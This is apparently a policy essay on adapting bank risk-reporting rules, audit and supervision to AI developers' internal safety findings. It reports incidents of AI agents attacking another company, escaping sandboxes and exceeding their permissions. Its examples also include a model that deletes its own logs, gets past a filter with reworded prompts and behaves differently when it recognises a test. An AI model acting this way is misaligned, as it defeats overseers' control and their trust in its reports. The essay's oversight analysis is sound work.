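Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Keach Hagey (2025) described two cases in the *Wall Street Journal* article *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4.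 Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. OpenAI's independent directors learned of this when an employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting where nobody had mentioned it.

OpenAI's next board rejected much of this account. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the previous board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because it was concerned about product safety or security, and his conduct did not require his removal. In May 2024, two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, wrote in *The Economist* that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model that had been available for more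 than eight months.

Their reply makes the silence about ChatGPT look less serious, since a small release of an existing model might not need the board's attention. It does not address the story about the three features, which depends on whether the documents contain the approvals. If Hagey's account is right, Toner discovered the problem only because she asked to see the documents supporting a spoken assurance.

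OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press accounts. Until then, nobody at OpenAI could have told the directors that its agents were the likely source. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all internal uses in which a model can operate other software.

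OpenAI took longer to report a breach of a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. The breach happened in June 2026. OpenAI knew of it in August and told the government on 10 September, ten to about forty days later. California's 15-day deadline may not have applied, because its definition of a critical safety incident focuses on deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developer to escape control. None of these dates is when OpenAI's directors heard of the breach.

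OpenAI reacted faster to an incident on 20 September, when a model in training used a faulty network setting to get limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese press report on OpenAI's November post. It disclosed the incident within about five days. The incident resembles the invented example, except that the model was already in training.

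The same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was allowed to do. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards. The test finding therefore reached someone who could stop the release.

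On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The first test took place in April, three months or more before the disclosure. The company then wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence that the models had goals of their own. It later withdrew that explanation, according to a list of criticisms that thezvi relayed. Directors who had received only the first explanation would have treated the breaches as a problem with the test setup.

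### What outsiders cannot see

The public can read the companies' policies and some of their reports, but not the papers that their boards receive. When Anthropic removes a passage from a Risk Report, it must disclose the removal and try to give a reason. It does not promise to publish staff comments on the draft or the quarterly updates on possible breaches. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a tester's objection reached the directors in the tester's own words.

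Decisions are also hard to trace to the people who made them. OpenAI has announced that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but its November post attributes the decision to the company as a whole. The leadership may have agreed to a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, or the board committee may have used its power to delay a release. If the leadership decided without the committee, the case shows that executives acted on a bad result, but not that the committee would have heard about the result if they had ignored it.

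Outside evaluators can see more than the public. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, questioned the methods of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi. Evaluators who review a report can find weaknesses in it, but they are less likely to discover a test result that staff left out unless they can also look at the original records or talk to the people who ran the tests.

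## Which reporting requirements carry over to AI safety findings

An AI developer's executives and directors, like outside evaluators, can judge only the test results that reach them. Banks had the same problem with exposures, and the Basel Committee issued BCBS 239 to address it. No one appears to have published a proposal to apply the Principles to AI developers' safety reports.

The closest work is about banks. *BCBS 239 in the agentic AI era*, by Moody's, suggests that a bank can use the data controls it built for the Principles to oversee its own AI systems. Moody's sells data and software to banks, so it has an interest in the idea. *Ontology drift is a challenge for explainable data governance* (2021) rates the eleven Principles by how much they matter to a bank's ability to explain its data, and rates the two on accuracy and the one on clarity highest. The paper calls these ratings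 subjective and does not discuss safety tests.

### Thirty-nine findings

Suppose a developer plans to release a model next week. Four of its teams and an outside evaluator have tested the model, and the teams have kept separate logs. A manager has summarised the results in a memo for the executives who will decide on the release.

| Source | Findings | Severe and still open | Severe findings in the memo |
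|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity team | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Biology team | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Model behaviour team | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Safeguards team | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicates among the four logs | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside evaluator | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 39 | 4 | 2 |

The memo describes two severe problems. The model wrote a working attack on widely used software for a user who claimed to be a security tester, and in 4 of 200 runs it reached the internet from a closed test computer. The executives do not learn that a reworded question got past the filter on biological weapons, or that the model once deleted part of the record of its own actions.

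Nobody hid anything. The manager searched the logs for "critical", but the safeguards team grades its findings from 1 (worst) to 4. The evaluator sent its report to the employee who had hired it, and he did not log the five findings. Ten of the 39 findings, including the internet finding, come from an earlier version of the model, and nobody has repeated the internet test since the developer trained the model further.

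Several clauses of BCBS 239 would have helped. Paragraph 37 calls for a common dictionary, which here would mean one severity scale for all teams. Principle 7 requires checking a report against its data, and with a common scale that check would have revealed the weakness in the filter. Otherwise the check might have missed it, because a colleague who also searched for "critical" would have counted two as well.

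The evaluator's findings fall under Principle 4, on completeness, and paragraph 19, which keeps a bank responsible for work it contracts out. The developer would need a list of everyone who has tested the model. Comparing that list with the logs would show that the evaluator had sent a report but the logs contained nothing from it. Both omissions are material under paragraph 23, because either piece of missing information could persuade the executives to postpone the release.

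The old findings are harder to deal with. Paragraph 34 makes a business owner responsible for keeping data current, which for a loan means entering the latest repayment. Updating a finding requires running the test again on the new version of the model. Until then, nobody knows whether further training has removed the problem, left it unchanged or made it worse. The corrected memo would list four severe findings and mark the one about internet access as awaiting a new test.

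The single identifiers in paragraph 33 are also not enough to remove the six duplicates. A bank can give a construction company a code and match entries by computer because the company exists independently of the bank's records. A finding exists only as somebody's description of what a model did. If the cybersecurity team logs "left the test environment" and the behaviour team logs "unexpected network traffic", a person has to read both records and decide whether they describe the same weakness. Another reader might find four duplicates, or eight. Merging can also lose information, for example if the reader keeps the milder of two grades, so the developer should link duplicates and keep both entries.

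Even a perfect register of findings would omit weaknesses that nobody tested for, and it might list two findings as moderate although they are severe together. A model that sometimes collects passwords it finds in files, and sometimes continues after a user tells it to stop, could do far more damage than a model with only one of these habits. The nearest equivalent in BCBS 239 is paragraph 59, under which banks should report concentrations between types of risk. A bank can often find these by adding up its loans, but a developer needs somebody to consider the findings together.

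### The eleven Principles

| Principle | Verdict for safety findings | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1, governance | Carries over | Each finding needs an owner who has it fixed or explains why it stays open |
| 2, data architecture | Needs change | Codes work for model versions, but people must decide whether two findings are the same |
| 3, accuracy and integrity | Fails | Nobody knows the true value that a test result should match, and automation can't do most of the merging; only the rules on definitions and on protecting records survive |
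| 4, completeness | Needs change | A developer can list every test it ran, but not everything dangerous that a model can do |
| 5, timeliness | Carries over | A finding has to arrive before the decision that depends on it |
| 6, adaptability | Carries over | After an incident, directors may want every finding on network access, for all versions |
| 7, accuracy of reports | Needs change | Staff can check a memo against the register, but must give ranges where the Principle expects exactness |
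| 8, comprehensiveness | Needs change | Capability thresholds replace limits in money, and reports must name the risks nobody has tested |
| 9, clarity and usefulness | Carries over | Most directors are not AI researchers, as many bank directors are not bankers |
| 10, frequency | Needs change | The risk can jump with a new version or a new use, so these should trigger a report |
| 11, distribution | Carries over | Confidentiality matters even more, since a finding may explain how to defeat a safeguard |

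### Adding up findings

The bank in the earlier example could add €400 million of loans to €250 million of derivatives and compare the sum with a limit. The developer's count of 39 findings is a poor measure of the danger, because one severe finding may matter more than the other 38 together and because the count also rises when the developer tests more. If a board treated a falling count as progress, the easiest way to please it would be to cut the testing budget.

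Paragraph 42 of BCBS 239 does not require banks to express all their risks in one unit. A developer could likewise report each kind of danger on its own scale, as long as it explained how it reached the figures.

Banks have limits for most of their risks. The thresholds in a developer's safety framework can serve the same purpose if they are specific enough. For example, a framework might require stricter safeguards once a model can complete 70 percent of a set of hacking tasks. Suppose the last model completed 41 percent and the new one completes 62. A report with only the new score would be accurate, but one with all three figures would show directors that another gain of 21 points would take the next model to 83 percent, well past the threshold. They could then ask whether the stricter safeguards will be ready in time.

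A developer could go further and turn every finding into an expected loss by multiplying the chance of a disaster by the loss it would cause. Such estimates would be weak because, as Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, many of the risks have no precedent, so there is little historical data and developers often have to rely on forecasts. If one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the expected loss differs by a factor of 100, and a single total would hide that disagreement from the board.

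### Test results have no ledger

A bank can check its risk data against its accounts, and its accounts against signed contracts. A developer can do something similar, but only in part. If it keeps the full record of every test run, someone with access to those records, and not just a summary, can check that the model reached the internet in 4 of 200 runs. Paragraph 36(e) likewise requires that a bank's risk staff have enough access to the data to reconcile them with the reports.

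But no record shows how often the model will do this when customers use it, which is the figure directors care about. Four runs in 200 is 2 percent. Even if the test is a fair sample of real use, chance alone could plausibly put the true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 percent. If a test of 200 runs finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent (roughly three divided by the number of runs). For a model that carries out a million such tasks a day, that would be 15,000 failures daily. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

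More runs make an estimate more precise, but they do not correct the error that arises if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Schuett warned that estimates would become less reliable if models learned to do this, and by August 2026 Anthropic was listing it among the limitations of its own risk report. Suppose a model reaches the internet in 2 percent of runs when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises four tests out of five, the measured rate will be 0.4 percent, a fifth of the rate in real use.

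The accounts are therefore a poor comparison for a safety test, and a bank's stress test is a better one. Its result does not appear in any ledger either. It depends on a scenario that somebody chose and on assumptions about how prices will move. In the spirit of paragraph 54, on the reliability of such estimates, the entry on internet access might read:

> In 4 of 200 runs, the 3 June version of the model reached the internet from a closed test computer. If customers' tasks resemble the test, the true rate is probably between 0.5 and 5 percent. The model never reached the internet in the 60 runs where it wrote that it might be in a test. In the other 140 the rate was 2.9 percent, so the test may understate the risk. The behaviour team will repeat the test on the release version by 20 June, and the head of safety recommends waiting for the result.

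The sentence about the 60 runs is useful, but directors should not rely heavily on it. There were only four escapes, and all four would fall among the other 140 runs about one time in four by chance. The model may also have recognised tests without writing that it had.

Bank stress tests are a useful model for AI safety tests, but they can miss serious risks. Citigroup's stress tests missed its subprime losses because the past prices they used included no comparable fall. A safety test can fail in the same way if the testers never try the approach an attacker would use, and a statement of its reliability will mislead if it covers only the error due to chance. The entry above at least gives the board the conditions under which the figure holds.

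### American guidance on model risk

Banks have long had separate rules for judging whether a model's estimates are reliable. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on "model risk", the danger of losing money by relying on a faulty or misused model. The regulators defined a model as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a formula that predicts how many borrowers will default. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

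Parts of the new text would suit a developer. A bank normally validates a model before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. In the example, the executives could release the model with its internet access switched off until the behaviour team had repeated the test. The agencies also describe an inventory of models in use or under development, which would show that 10 of the findings belong to an earlier version.

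Two other ideas fill gaps in BCBS 239. "Effective challenge" means criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. BCBS 239 requires independent validation of the data process, but does not require anyone to dispute a risk report's conclusions. The agencies also consider it sound practice to assess models together, because several may depend on the same data or assumptions. If the four teams all use one badly set up test system, all four logs may be wrong at once, much as everyone at UBS relied on the same AAA ratings.

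The guidance also covers "outcomes analysis", in which a bank compares a model's estimates with what later happened. A test result lacks this comparison, but a developer could add it by predicting from its tests how often employees will see the model break a restriction, then counting the cases during internal use. If the tests predict 2 cases per thousand tasks and employees record 10, the developer learns, before any customer uses the model, that its tests underestimated the rate. The method does not work for rare disasters, because the aim is to prevent them entirely, which would leave no outcomes to compare.

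In a footnote, however, the agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion covers banks' use of such systems, which is all the agencies could have regulated here. Banks should still use their general risk management to decide what controls these systems need. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI.

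The banks liked the exclusion. Rob Nichols, the president of the American Bankers Association, said the old guidance had created great uncertainty because examiners often applied it to AI (*Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). However, Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still address the risks, and Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools for checking that AI systems operate safely.

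The footnote is only weak evidence that the methods fail for AI, since the agencies cited novelty and speed and did not reject any particular method. The main text gives a better reason for doubt. There the agencies write that sound development generally begins with a clear statement of the model's purpose, and that using a model for anything else adds risk. A bank can validate a loan-default formula because it knows what the formula is for. A general-purpose AI model has no such defined purpose, so its developer can validate it for certain uses, or test it for certain dangers, but cannot validate it as a whole.

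The guidance also sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. Anyone who wants binding rules for developers could borrow its ideas but would have to make them enforceable by other means.

### Three lines and an internal auditor

Effective challenge requires people who are assigned to do it. Schuett (2022) proposed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that AI companies copy the banks' three lines of defence. The first line would consist of research leads and product managers, with the executives above them ultimately responsible. The second line would consist of risk managers, led by a chief risk officer, and the legal and compliance team, which has its own chief. He advised against simply giving the second-line role to the existing technical safety, ethics or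 policy teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. The third line would be an internal audit team that reports to the board.

In the example, this would make the risk managers responsible for the register. The four teams would continue to test and keep their logs, and the risk managers would combine the logs and collect the evaluator's report. An internal auditor would then check whether the risk managers had missed anyone.

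Schuett thinks one of the best arguments for the model is that internal auditors would find practices that look good on paper but do not work. Another is that it closes the gaps that appear when nobody is responsible for a risk or when two teams each assume the other is handling it. Having several teams do the same work wastes money, but he would accept that for catastrophic risks. By that standard, the developer's six duplicates are a minor drawback of thorough testing, while the evaluator's five unlogged findings are a serious failure.

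Schuett reports several objections to the three lines model. Business units, the first line, often profit from taking risks, and the second line may be too close to them or too unskilled to object. It may also not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya described a common complaint about the model as "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". These problems occurred at UBS and Credit Suisse, where risk managers gave way to the business side.

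There is also little evidence that the model works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, although 88 percent of the 415 chief auditors who answered a 2021 survey in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said their organisations had adopted it. The evidence on internal audit alone is somewhat better. In a survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. But the sample was small, and the survey measured managers' perceptions rather than actual risk.

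Schuett's 2023 article argues for the auditor in more detail. Part-time directors rely on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and a chief auditor tells the board how much to trust that report. In the example, the auditor would accept that the model reached the internet in 4 runs but might say that the developer's method of collecting findings was unreliable.

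Internal auditors could also examine the tests, which Schuett says may mislead for several reasons. The developer may never have tested for a certain capability, or laboratory results may not hold in the outside world. The people who run the tests often built the model and want to release it. Most tests also record what a model does but not why, which is a problem if the model can deceive its testers. Schuett suggests that auditors compare the developer's choice of tests with those of other companies, sit in on discussions of the results, and try to predict later results from early ones. If the predictions fail, decision-makers know to trust the tests less. Auditors could also receive complaints from employees who fear their managers.

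Schuett concedes that auditors slow things down, that executives may find informal ways to influence them, and that few people know both auditing and AI. None of these objections seems decisive. A delay of some weeks might even benefit the developer, and Citigroup's auditors showed in 2026 that an internal team can refuse to sign off work that the bank badly wants to finish. The shortage of skills is the most serious objection, because an auditor who does not understand a test cannot tell a harmless result from a flawed one. When Schuett wrote, none of the frontier developers appeared to have an internal audit function for these risks. The EU's Code of Practice has since called for a comparable check from its signatories.

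*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) describes how such a team could audit the model, the systems around it, or the way people make decisions. In the example, a model audit would repeat the tests behind the four severe findings. A system audit would check whether the logs feed the register and whether monitoring would detect an escape. A governance audit would check whether the executives had read a complete memo before they decided.

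Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest, because both the models and the methods for bypassing their safeguards keep changing. Governance findings last longer but can diverge from actual practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and written procedures in 2017 but still failed to fix a known vulnerability that hackers then exploited.

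Any auditor would struggle to keep up with AI model releases. Companies normally audit their riskiest areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover roughly one release in three. They recommend extra reviews after incidents or unexpected gains in capability. These reviews can give limited assurance within six to eight weeks, but that is still about half the time between releases. For the riskiest findings, a developer would probably have to build the audit into the release process and accept the delay.

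The other difficulty is deciding how much auditors should see. Auditors who see everything can judge best, but each additional person with access to a model's code or to dangerous test results increases the risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists and decides how much each of them sees. Limited access leaves reviewers with weaker evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive material. A reviewer in that position could spot a faulty argument in the release memo, but would have little chance of noticing a finding that nobody had logged.

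### Reports to people outside the company

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety information outside the company, to governments, other developers and independent experts. All three groups would receive test results, evidence of dangerous abilities and descriptions of safeguards. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details, such as how a developer trains its next model. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, which would have to file such reports and would also receive them.

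The proposal by Kolt and colleagues covers much more than most incident reporting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes incident reporting as documenting cases in which AI has directly or indirectly caused harm. None of the 39 findings would count under that definition, since they all come from tests in which nobody was hurt. Kolt and colleagues include the results of tests by outsiders and "near misses", in which harm could have occurred but did not. They also want developers to report when their own procedures were ineffective or were not used, which would cover the evaluator's forgotten report.

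Under the principle of reciprocity, a developer would receive other companies' findings only if it contributed its own. This gives companies a reason to take part and prevents free riding, but it could also leave the most careless developer without the warnings it needs most. If a rival's model has the same weakness as the example's biology filter, telling the rival would make the public safer, whether or not it had contributed anything. So urgent warnings should probably be exempt from this rule.

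Kolt and colleagues admit that their categories overlap. For example, a new method of making a model follow instructions is a safeguard that rivals should see, but it is also a commercial advantage that should be withheld from them. Kolt and colleagues also expect governments to need time and skilled staff before they can protect, understand and act on such reports.

A duty to report to the government might also improve the board's information, because a developer has to assemble a complete list before it can send one. But lawyers might send all 39 findings to a ministry while executives and directors kept reading a memo with two severe ones. The ECB tried to prevent a similar split by asking banks to apply the same data rules to board reports and supervisory returns. A developer could avoid it by drawing the memo and the government's report from one register, so that a correction in either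 would reach the other.

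## How AI developers' internal reports could be checked and enforced

In the example of the 39 findings, the executives read about two severe problems when there were four. The manager who wrote the memo believed it was complete, so asking him would not have revealed the omission. Someone had to compare the memo with the logs and the evaluator's report, and then make the company correct it. Bank supervisors have the access and powers to do both, but few authorities have them over AI developers.

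### Bank supervisors and AI authorities

A bank needs a licence to operate, and supervisors can raise its capital requirement or restrict its business. Large American banks also have examiners working inside them. Chris Hughes writes in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*, an Arabic-language newspaper column, that these examiners meet staff, read internal documents, follow daily operations and can force a bank to correct its faults. Paragraph 76 of BCBS 239 also requires that supervisors have access to a bank's internal validation and audit reports. Supervisors generally keep what they learn confidential, so a bank can show them an embarrassing document without revealing it to its rivals.

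| Authority | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Bank supervisors | Internal documents, and staff and managers at work | New business, acquisitions and payments to shareholders |
| EU AI Office | Documents on request, and the models themselves for testing | Sale of a model in the EU |
| California and New York | Published frameworks and incident reports, and more through subpoenas | Nothing directly, but they can ask a court for penalties or orders |
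| British and American AI institutes | What developers agree to show them | Nothing |
| Outside evaluators | What their contract with the developer allows | Nothing |

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, comes closest to a bank supervisor. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these powers only in August 2026, so there is little record of how it uses them, and the AI Act does not provide for Commission staff to work inside the companies.

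The United States has no federal AI law. After the midterm elections of November 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the new Democratic majorities to press for one, but thought that divided government made its scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Meanwhile, states are using existing laws. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, under its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Those laws suit cases where a company has misled or endangered the public, but leaving a finding out of a board paper does not obviously break them. A developer could also reduce its legal risk by promising less in public.

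Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues that supervision might best manage the risks of AI while leaving room for innovation. The article *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* describes supervision as combining powers to gather information with wide discretion in using them. Discretion suits a field in which a detailed rule can be out of date within a year. The article considers supervisors often effective but concedes that they sometimes use this power with limited accountability. They were not effective in the spring of 2023, when three American banks under their supervision failed. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, begins with these failures, the second, third and fourth largest in the country's history by nominal size.

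### Data requests at short notice

Suppose a regulator asks the developer on Monday morning for every finding on network access, in every version of the model, by Wednesday evening. Staff would have to search four logs with different severity scales, and they would miss anything in the evaluator's report, which nobody had logged. A regulator that had also asked the evaluator for its report could spot the gap at once. It needs this second source because a developer, like a bank, can meet a deadline with a wrong answer. The request is easy to make, and it tests whether the developer can quickly gather all its findings on a subject, which directors will need after an incident.

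Such a check works only if the regulator has a legal right to a quick answer. In September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. The complaint says OpenAI sent mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general.

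If the complaint is accurate, the state still lacked a full list about two months after asking. A company facing a lawsuit has good reason to hand over as little as the law allows. A supervisor who deals with the company every week could ask for the list within a few days, and would have a clear breach to punish if the company missed the deadline. Requests with short deadlines carry over to AI more easily than any other tool in BCBS 239.

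### Independent validation

BCBS 239 lets a supervisor require an independent review of a bank's data. Nonprofit evaluators have begun to do similar work at AI developers, with the developers' agreement. Outsiders used to test models mostly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

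Evaluators can examine those procedures if they work inside the company. Anthropic cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would show the material to outsiders, who would then publish their conclusions. OpenAI followed a month later with four evaluators, which it presented in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe terms that differ widely.

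| Evaluator | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged papers or model architecture | Its findings, without approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Only what Anthropic approves |
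| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with access limited to agreed areas | Public reports, including the conditions and limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests of model behaviour | Findings on released models only, subject to redactions |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but concluded that the company had not kept Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

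Transluce's agreement does give directors information that executives have not filtered. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can complain to the committee directly about restrictions on its work. In the example, such a clause would have brought the evaluator's five findings to the directors even though the employee who hired the evaluator forgot to log them. The clause adds almost no burden, and a law could require it in every such contract.

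A validator can also disagree with the company about how close a model is to a threshold. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive other non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A bank supervisor in that position could order the bank to act on the stricter assessment. METR could publish its opinion, but the decision was Anthropic's.

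The review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that would make the next major model due at about the same time, so directors may have to decide on it before reading the review of the last one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, METR has too few staff, and some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies, as METR discloses. Anthropic published its terms a month later. The terms let METR publish without approval, which addresses part of the criticism because METR could tell the public if Anthropic shut it out, but the arrangement still depends on Anthropic keeping its promise.

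Commercial ties are a greater concern with Accenture, which also evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Two proposals in Congress would make outside evaluation a legal duty. One is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require independent audits and incident reports, as described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The other is Anthropic's draft, under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could accept payment from the developer as long as it did not depend on the result. They would have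 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

A regulator could strengthen either scheme by assigning the evaluators itself and rotating them regularly. The OCC lets a lead examiner stay at one bank for at most five years, and Hughes suggests a three-year limit for AI because the technology changes so fast.

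### A named executive

An AI law could follow the ECB in making a top executive responsible for the data, and require that person to sign each safety report before it goes to the board. By signing, the executive would confirm that the report includes every severe finding the company knows of, whether from its own staff or from outsiders, and lists the tests that staff have not repeated on the current version. An executive who had to sign the memo in the example would probably have asked all four teams for their lists and called the evaluator.

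Whoever signs a report must have the authority to hold back a release. Otherwise a company can give the job to someone who can't refuse, just as a bank can make a chief risk officer responsible for data that a trading desk controls. The law should punish signatories only if they knew of a gap or made no reasonable effort to find it. If an honest mistake could end a career, few qualified people would take the post, and those who did would fill their statements with legal caveats.

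### Deadlines with daily penalties

Bank supervisors often let deadlines slip. A penalty that grows automatically each day would mean they didn't have to decide every month whether a delay had become serious. The ECB's penalty against ABANCA worked this way. An AI regulator could order a developer to enter all outside evaluators' reports in its register by 1 March, and charge it a share of its revenue for each day it is late.

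A developer that earns $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, would owe $5 million a day at the maximum rate in EU banking law, or about $900 million over six months. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which this developer earns in about 15 minutes.

Automatic penalties suit tasks that an inspector can check with a yes or a no, but they would do harm if a regulator applied them to matters of judgement. If developers had to fix every severe finding within 30 days, the easiest way to comply would often be to regrade the finding as moderate, much as Silicon Valley Bank changed the assumptions in its risk model instead of its bond holdings.

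### Delaying training or release

Paragraphs 80 and 81 of BCBS 239 let supervisors limit a bank's growth, or delay a new venture, until its risk data are good enough. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a delay to a release or to the next large training run. In the example, a regulator could keep the model from customers until the register included the evaluator's report and the behaviour team had repeated the internet test. To do this, the regulator would have to prove only that the company did not yet know how dangerous the model was.

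Anthropic's draft bill sets a much higher bar. The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and only a federal judge could order the halt, at the Commerce Department's request. Poor internal reports leave out the kind of evidence this test requires, so a developer with a bad register would be harder to stop than one with a good register. A separate, milder power to delay a model because of inadequate reporting would remove that advantage.

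Delaying a model's release does not protect the public from harm it causes during testing. OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they attacked Hugging Face. The regulator would therefore also need power over internal use. It could, for instance, allow a model to run only without internet access, or only for a small research team, until the reports were complete.

The American government has already used export controls to force a developer to suspend models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's newest models, which stayed suspended for nearly three weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that informal negotiations ended the restriction, and cite legal scholars who consider such methods less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes. The episode shows that a government can act within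 days, but it gave other developers little guidance on how to avoid the same treatment, which a published standard for adequate reporting would provide.

Delay is a strong incentive because it is expensive. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of it, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams. Spread evenly, the part it cannot cancel comes to about $114 million a day. Some of those computers could run existing models during a delay, so the loss would be smaller, but it would still far exceed a $1 million fine. The cost would also make a regulator reluctant to order a delay, just as bank supervisors were reluctant to use their strongest tools. A regulator might act more readily if the law let it start with a one-week delay and lengthen it only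 if the company did nothing.

### Company accounts and aviation

Parts of this design exist in other industries. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, makes chief executives and chief financial officers certify their company's financial reports. Managers must assess the internal controls behind the accounts, and an outside auditor must also give an opinion on them, except at smaller listed companies. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2013 that these exempt companies had generally corrected published accounts more often than the others. That is some evidence that the audits help, although smaller companies may simply make more mistakes.

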